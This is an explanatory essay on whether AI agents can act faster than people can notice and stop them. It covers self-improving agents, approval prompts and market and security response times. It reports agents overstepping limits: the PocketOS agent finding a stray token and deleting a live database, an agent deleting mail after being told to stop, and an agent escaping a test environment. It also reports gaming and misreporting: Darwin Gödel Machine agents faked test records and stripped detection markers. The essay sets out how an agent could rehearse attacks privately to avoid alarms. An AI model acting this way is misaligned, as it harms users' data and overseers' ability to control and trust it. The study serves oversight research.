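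They also found that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting mistakes in an evaluator. For example, if the scoring program tolerated small rounding errors, the search could find "solutions" that consisted of rounding errors. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

Even a slightly unreliable evaluator can accept mostly worthless changes. Of the same 100,000 proposals, 100 are real improvements. If the evaluator accepts all of those and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, it also lets through 999 worthless changes, so about ten in every eleven changes that the system builds on are worthless.

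Many jobs have no evaluator, because nobody can write a short program that scores something like a business strategy or a research question. People can judge the results instead, but that slows the loop to human speed. Another AI model can judge them quickly, but it makes mistakes that the search can exploit. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, said in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification" (Schlak, 2026). A system that can't tell whether its last change helped may stop making progress after one round.

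### The 3-SAT result

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set so that every rule in a list is satisfied. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position.

Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Faster methods than trying every setting have existed for decades, but even with the best one, the guaranteed running time still grew by about 31% per switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) on the hardest cases with *n* switches. Computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems were also hard.

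The hypothesis is false. OpenAI's refutation came out on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's soon after. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the OpenAI algorithm's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out some less important factors, it is

2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction after *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

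Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. One copy of Claude Fable 5.1 would take about two and a half days to write that many tokens, which would cost $700 at its public price. The internal model may well be slower or more expensive, but OpenAI's agents used 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, about 9,000 times as many.

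Impagliazzo called the first version of the manuscript that OpenAI sent out completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and a team of outside experts prepared a clearer one before publication. OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. So experts can understand an AI's invention fairly quickly if they know it exists and have time to study it. Someone on call at night has none of these advantages, but they don't need to understand a program's mathematics to switch it off.

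### Why a better algorithm can be useless in practice

The hypothesis was about how running time grows as problems get larger without limit, so the improvement can begin at sizes that no computer will ever handle. The fraction in the formula shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constants ignored, it equals 1 at 65,536 switches, which is no better than trying every setting. It falls to one half only at about 10⁷⁷ switches, roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

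Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the constants chosen in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm is just a plain search through every setting until the problem reaches 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm is therefore no faster than that search on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

It also doesn't carry over to hard problems in general. Fortnow points out that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Meanwhile, chip designers have long used programs that solve many 3-SAT-like problems with millions of variables. Those programs have no good worst-case guarantee, but the worst case seldom comes up.

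The most inventive algorithm that AI has produced would therefore be useless to an agent facing a real obstacle. But the result does establish that a model can reach the top of the scale by itself on a precisely stated problem, possibly at a modest cost. The same ability will probably produce something practical eventually.

Cryptography is a good test because people deliberately design its algorithms to be hard to break. Anthropic reported that Claude, which had already found programming errors in widely used encryption software, could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. Such a flaw affects every program that implements the algorithm correctly, not just the users of one faulty program. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with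 old 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys, using less computation. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure.

Another Google system, Cogentic, produced six mathematical papers with no human involvement after the first prompt, and Google published them all on one day in November 2026. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) describes a factoring algorithm from one of the papers, with a far better proven running time than the previous best, from 1992. The algorithm doesn't endanger encryption, because the factoring methods people use were already about that fast, though nobody had proved it.

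### Agents that rewrite their own software

More than 20 years ago the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs turned out to be extremely hard to construct. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model plus the program that gives it instructions and tools. The agent reviews records of tasks it failed, suggests a change to its own program and writes the code. The system then tests the changed agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The system picks agents from this archive to change further. As with AlphaEvolve, weaker versions stay available, and some of the best agents descended from ones that had scored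 worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were ordinary, such as adding a tool for viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and writing several solutions and choosing between them. They also helped when the improved agent used a different language model.

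A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, an average of roughly four hours and $275 a round. This is slow enough for people to step in many times if they monitor the run, and they have reason to, because the scoring problem occurred here too. Some agents wrote fake records of tests they never ran. The researchers added a check based on special markers in the output, and one agent then got a perfect score by removing the markers.

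The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. It got better results than its predecessor with less processor time.

These systems change the software around the model and leave the model's weights alone. The agent at the end of the two weeks had the same underlying model as the agent at the start, with better tools and instructions. This limits how far the process can go, because tools can't supply an ability that the model lacks. It also makes the change easy to undo, since restoring the old software removes it. Nobody has yet built an AI that can produce a complete, improved copy of itself, Schlak reports, although AI can already improve small parts of its own software, including code that affects how quickly models train. (What happens if such gains compound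 is a separate matter.)

Agents can also build tools during a task. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia and colleagues (2025) started with an agent that could do little except run commands, and encouraged it to write its own tools when they would help. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved about 75% of the tasks in a version of SWE-bench, compared with about 71% without tool-making. That gain of about four points is small next to the Darwin Gödel Machine's thirty, but it required no two-week search beforehand. This ability is more relevant to the speed argument, because an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle has to deal with it on the spot.

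A run on a much harder problem had a similar pattern. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed, and Sumner told it to try again. Anthropic reports that Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which each take on part of a job. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens and didn't settle the hypothesis, but they produced a new result about the function at its centre. Sumner contributed no mathematics, but Claude might have stopped after the 650 failures if he hadn't prompted it again.

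### Puzzles and live systems

A serious objection to using any of this as evidence about loss of control is that scored puzzles differ from live networks. In a scored puzzle, the rules stay the same, a program can recognise success, and failure uses only computing time. On a live network, defenders can change a password halfway through an attempt, an agent may not be able to tell a real database from a decoy, and, most importantly, failed attempts can raise an alarm. Claude's 650 bad ideas about prime numbers carried no such risk. On this view, AI has become inventive where experimenting is safe, which is little evidence of how it would perform when people are trying to stop it.

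The best reply is that an agent can often turn a live problem into a puzzle. Much of the software that companies run is open source or on sale to anyone, so an agent could install its own copy and practise attacking it in private until it found a method that worked, then use that method on the real system. Many attempts are also easy to score, because a server either grants access or refuses it. Schlak recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown trick to escape from a protected test environment, got onto the internet and stole data from another AI company. Nobody discovered this for several days.

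One case isn't enough to show how often this would work. Rehearsing a break-in on a private copy also has limits, because the copy contains the target's software but not its settings, alarms or staff. Even a thousand rehearsals wouldn't show an agent whether someone would notice its first real attempt.

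## Can an AI run the code it writes without a person's approval?

Code has no effect until a computer runs it. An AI could write a program that wipes a company's records, but the company would lose nothing if the program stayed in a chat window. People can let an AI write code without letting it run any, but many now let an agent run most of the code it writes without asking for approval.

### How much an agent may do without asking

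In the most restrictive arrangement, the AI only suggests code. A person reads each suggestion and decides whether to run it, so the pace is limited by how quickly that person can read, copy and paste.

In the next setup, the agent can run commands itself, but it first shows the user each one and waits for a click to approve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default in early 2026.

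A looser arrangement requires approval only for risky commands. The user can list harmless commands in advance, or a second AI model can judge whether each command is risky as it comes up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a model. The agent can read files, and edit those in its own project, without a check. Most other actions go to the checking model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

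The least restrictive of the usual arrangements is full autonomy within set limits. The agent works without asking for approval in a sandbox, where it might have free use of one folder but no internet access. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but the limits hold only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland built the sandbox for Cursor, a coding tool that runs models from several companies. Their *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* explains that even basic tests can require more access than a strict sandbox gives, so agents also need a way to run some commands outside it. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists a mode called Run Everything, which has no sandbox and no checks.

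The default settings of AI coding tools became less restrictive during 2026. In May, Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, though they can get the same behaviour by leaving their list of pre-approved commands empty. Anthropic made its automatic check the default for individual subscribers and teams in August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never ask for approval.

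### Credentials

A credential proves to a computer system that its holder may use that system. People mostly use passwords, while programs often use tokens, which are long strings of characters sent with each request. The system looks up what the token permits and carries out any request it allows. This is much like a hotel key card, which opens the lock for whoever holds it and can be issued for one room or for the whole building.

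Coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. If an engineer can change the company's live website from a laptop, an agent on that laptop may be able to do so too, and may also be able to use any token saved in a file there. By default, Cursor lets its agents read files outside the project they are working on.

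Instructions don't limit an agent in the same way. "Never delete anything without asking" is just more text for the model to take into account when it picks its next step. The model will usually comply, but the instruction can't stop it if it doesn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. If its credentials had allowed it only to read mail, its attempts to delete messages would have failed with errors.

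The most harm an agent could do therefore depends on the credentials it has or can find. Agents sometimes use access that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error partway through a job and began searching settings files for other tokens. The company's automatic check is now designed to block such searches.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its requests for approval, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, because someone who read every request in full would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless.

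To find out whether people were checking what they approved, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person approve whatever the check let through would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

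The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval. The automatic check also did somewhat worse on Anthropic's earlier collection of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, missing 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably worse than manual approval for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes that company's similar check as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

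Independent studies also find that many people barely read the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Just under half said they read the prompts carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

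Suppose an engineer gets 100 approval prompts a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading one properly takes 20 seconds. The engineer would spend 33 minutes a day reading, or about five and a half hours for each dangerous command found. Refusing a command also holds up the work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that an agent's speed is pointless if it needs a click every ten seconds. The problem gets worse when someone runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts.

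An approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effects, so even a careful reader may not learn much from it. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for users to make an informed choice.

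People supervise AI agents better when they are asked fewer and clearer questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved each action from a plain description blocked roughly 60% of the seven, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers blocked when reviewing commands.

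Another group in Yan's experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked. Rules set in advance can protect people from approving by habit, but only if they are willing to choose "never".

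### Leaving the agent alone

Many users turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Other users write a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without approval, which in practice allows almost everything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed. Watching could help catch a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but it does little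 to stop a single command that deletes a database.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in every thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. By the summer, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro was running research agents overnight and having people review their work in the morning.

Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample. Claude classified the actions without information about whether a person later checked the work.

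### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup where engineers try things out. It found that some credentials didn't match.
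2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data.
4. It sent Railway one short command with the token attached. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, without asking for confirmation.

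The deletion took nine seconds, but that excludes the time the agent spent diagnosing the problem and finding the token, which Crane doesn't give. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the command and that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared or read Railway's documentation. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane says match the real ones. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that this "confession" is text a model generated afterwards, not a record of what led to the deletion. The facts are consistent with a wrong guess, but the agent's explanation isn't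 enough to confirm it.

No person helped diagnose the problem, write the command or run it, and Crane mentions no approval prompt. A prompt might not have helped much, because it would have shown the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, with no sign that the number belonged to the live database. An attentive engineer might have wondered why the agent was deleting anything, but most of Anthropic's testers would probably have clicked "approve".

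Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

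Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster. The rental firms had waited more than a day, although Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two of them were in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

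A delay before deletions became final would have prevented the loss. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

A token with fewer permissions might also have stopped the agent, but the two companies disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens all had full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, though the setup process didn't make this obvious. But a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live database. To be safe, the token would have had to allow only changes to domains.

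### Who can take the permission back

People who doubt the speed argument can point out that operators chose all of these arrangements and can reverse them. A company's administrators can turn off Claude Code's automatic mode for all staff, and Cursor's customers can restrict which modes their employees use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If agents act unsupervised only where someone has allowed it, an operator who finds the risk too high can stop them the same day.

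However, slow human review and competition push operators to grant more autonomy. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human review "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that people who use the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most productive users adopted it first. If the mode does raise output, a company that insists on approving every command misses a gain that its competitors get. Even Crane, days after losing the database, told ABC News that "you'd be stupid not to" use AI and that he would keep using it every day.

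Operators therefore seem unlikely to return to approving every command, and the evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that doing so wouldn't make anyone much safer. Restricting what agents can access is more promising, because a token with narrow permissions doesn't interrupt the work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through in Anthropic's test. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This requires an operator to know about every token an agent might find and what each one permits, but Crane didn't know that his token could delete the database or that the backups would be deleted too.

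## How long do people take to notice, understand and stop a machine?

When an agent doesn't need approval to act, people can only catch it after it has started. Reflexes are usually the smallest part of their response time, though the speed argument often brings reflexes to mind, as in Wiener's car example. Researchers have measured reflexes far more precisely than the rest of response time.

### Reflexes

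People respond fastest when they expect a single signal and have one thing to do, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. According to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), Francis Galton reported reaction times below 190 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for young people in the 19th century. Recent studies report longer times, partly because the computers that run the tests add delays.

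People take longer to react when they have to choose between responses. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, people had to tell a target from other shapes, some of which resembled it. The average response time rose from 476 milliseconds in the youngest group to 595 in the oldest.

Claude Fable 5.1 can write about 30 tokens in half a second, enough for a command that deletes a folder. Even someone with a finger on the stop button couldn't reliably press it in time. But a half-second delay in responding makes almost no difference to a break-in that lasts several hours.

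Most people who supervise an agent are more like a driver who has let the car drive itself than someone waiting with a finger on a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of how long drivers take to regain control from an automated car. The average times are mostly a few seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and age had no consistent effect.

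*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in the time drivers take to resume control. This is much larger than any plausible gain from faster reflexes.

These figures may make drivers look safer than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis of 129 studies used averages, so some drivers could have taken much longer, and collisions come from the slow outliers. The analysis also measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they then drove. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas someone taking over from a coding agent may have to read through hours of its work first.

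### Watching for something that rarely happens

An alert can help only if the system detects that something is wrong. Otherwise, somebody has to keep watching, which people do badly. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research back to 1948, when Mackworth found that people became less likely to spot brief targets the longer they watched for them. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed.

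According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, vigilance typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the decline in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over half an hour of monotonous work. Someone overseeing a research agent overnight would have to watch it for many times longer.

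Psychologists describe what goes wrong in two main ways. Watchers may become less able to tell a target from everything else, or they may start to want more evidence before they report one. In the second case, a person could see an agent run an odd command, think it was probably fine and say nothing. A clearer screen wouldn't help much with that.

### Price swings shorter than a reaction

Stock markets offer the most data on software that acts faster than people can. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very brief swings. They counted a swing if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 swings, about 12 per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

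The sizes of swings that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in markets, in which doubling the size of a move makes it rarer by a fixed factor. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter swings, the pattern began to break down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for sudden rises. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, so they suggested that at around this timescale people no longer influence prices and only machines do.

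The proposed explanation for the swings is that too many traders use the same strategy. Each trader in the model chooses whether to buy or sell using a strategy based on whether the price rose or fell in each of its last *m* moves. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. If *m* is 3, there are 16, so 1,000 traders average more than 60 to a strategy, and the price moves sharply when they all buy or sell together. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and few traders share one. Very fast programs have to be simple and can't consult much past information, so many of them end up sharing a strategy.

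The match with the chess figure is suggestive, but the data didn't identify who was trading. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 5,529 similar events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%, so most of the swing could have come from one person placing one large order. The paper's data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is a weakness in a study of such brief events.

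Members of the same research group later used much finer data in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). They found 526 events among 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events came from American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before a swing, and the biggest jumps often involved little trading. This suggests that the swings mostly happen when there are few offers near the current price, so even a modest order moves the price a long way. Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out other causes.

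If they are right, machines reacting to one another cause fewer of these swings than Johnson and colleagues thought. But the swings are still over before anyone can step in, whether people or machines start them. They also do little damage, since each affects only one stock. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reported in 2017 that about a dozen a day still occurred, and that they were so common that many traders had stopped tracking them. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost fully reversed after the next trade, though about 30% had recovered by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades. So software has outpaced human reactions thousands of times without causing a disaster.

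### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, a crash across the US stock market unfolded over minutes rather than milliseconds. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and a few shares briefly lost nearly all their value. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

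The investigators traced the trouble to an automated program that began at 2:32 p.m. to sell a large quantity of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The steepest fall started at about 2:41. At 2:45:28 an automatic stop at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, halted them for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, then began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices until about 3 p.m.

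CME Group, which owns the exchange, gave its pause some of the credit for the recovery. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but there is decent evidence that the pause helped. The share market, which had no such mechanism, had been falling in step with the E-mini and kept falling steeply after the pause. Still, this was only one crash, and the E-mini might have turned at that moment anyway.

The steep fall lasted more than four minutes before the pause, about 500 times as long as a person takes to choose between two buttons. *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper written for the UK government, argues that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle have stepped in. Knowing whether to press it would have been much harder. A price can fall quickly because software is malfunctioning or because investors have had bad news, and halting a market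 that is working properly is costly. The regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and almost five months to publish full ones, but the five-second pause stopped the crash without any explanation of its cause.

### Intruders who stay for weeks

In computer security, most of the delay comes before anyone notices a problem. The two best-known sets of figures come from Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that sells investigations and advice, and CrowdStrike, which sells security software. Both companies profit from fear of intruders. They also see only the cases that reach them, so their figures may not represent intrusions in general.

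*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders had a median "dwell time" of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before the victim finds out, so it is close to the unnoticed interval. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got themselves hired as IT workers. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases.

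Intruders can reach other machines in that time. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move to a second machine after first getting into a network. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the shortest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

A dwell time of 14 days is almost 700 times as long as a breakout time of 29 minutes. The two companies studied different intrusions, and one figure is a median and the other a mean, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the gap is wide enough that comparing them is still useful. If an intruder has already been inside for two weeks, a security team gains very little by responding in one minute instead of an hour. The 29 minutes matter when an alarm goes off at the first break-in, because the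 team then has a chance to confine the intruder to one machine.

A short dwell time doesn't always mean that the defenders did well, because a criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom reveals the intrusion on purpose, after the damage is done. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on devices such as routers that lack the usual monitoring, so defenders in general did not necessarily get worse. Kutscher describes one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, with dwell times of nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the program, they can no longer look up how the intruder got in, which can make the intrusion slower to understand.

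Attackers have become faster partly by preparing earlier. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, which carries out the main attack. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An AI agent could likewise do the slow work in advance, leaving people only seconds to respond once the visible part begins.

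### Fast or hidden

Kutscher divides the intruders of 2025 into criminals, who sought immediate impact, and spies, who went to great lengths to stay hidden. That points to a weakness in the speed argument, because an agent that tries many things quickly leaves failed logins, crashed programs and unusual traffic, any of which could alert people before it has done any harm.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone. The chance of at least one alert is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. These figures are the same whether the agent makes the attempts in a minute or over a month, so speed alone doesn't help it avoid notice.

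Once people have been alerted, a faster agent is more likely to succeed before they stop it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and people need 15 minutes after the alert to stop the agent, an agent that makes one attempt a minute gets 15 attempts and has a 7% chance of succeeding. At one attempt a second, it gets 900 attempts, and its chance is about 99%.

Real alarms often catch fast agents more easily than this, because they react to the rate of failures. Five wrong passwords in a minute may lock an account when five in a month would not. An agent could avoid such an alarm by slowing down, but it would lose its speed advantage. It could also spread the attempts across many accounts, or rehearse first on a private copy of the software. Rehearsal is probably the more worrying option, because it lets an agent act fast without triggering the alarm.

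All of this assumes that somebody acts on the alerts. Imagine a company that gets 1,000 alerts a day, one of which is real, and needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all would take 167 hours, so 21 people would have to work on it full time. The company would sensibly check the serious-looking ones first, but the early signs of an intrusion often look minor. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, but that requires enough staff to check them. OpenAI missed warnings about its own agents in 2026, and one of the costliest software failures in financial history began with 97 emails that nobody acted on.

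### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings, describes what followed.

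The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On August 1, when customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest of the function, so it kept sending orders.

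The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They named the function that was about to fail, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they came in.

Senior staff saw when the market opened that a huge volume of shares was piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. They couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring program didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had no automatic stop, so the server kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause.

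In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They presumably guessed that the update was to blame, which is often true when software fails just after an update. But removing the new code left Power Peg on those servers too, and they began to do what the eighth was doing.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, its system had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm ultimately lost more than $460 million.

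| Stage | Time on August 1 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning emails arrive, but nobody acts on them | 8:01 to 9:30 | 89 minutes |
| Detecting: senior staff see the shares piling up | About 9:30 | Very short |
| Understanding and deciding: staff look for the cause and try fixes | 9:30 to about 10:15 | Nearly all of the 45 minutes |
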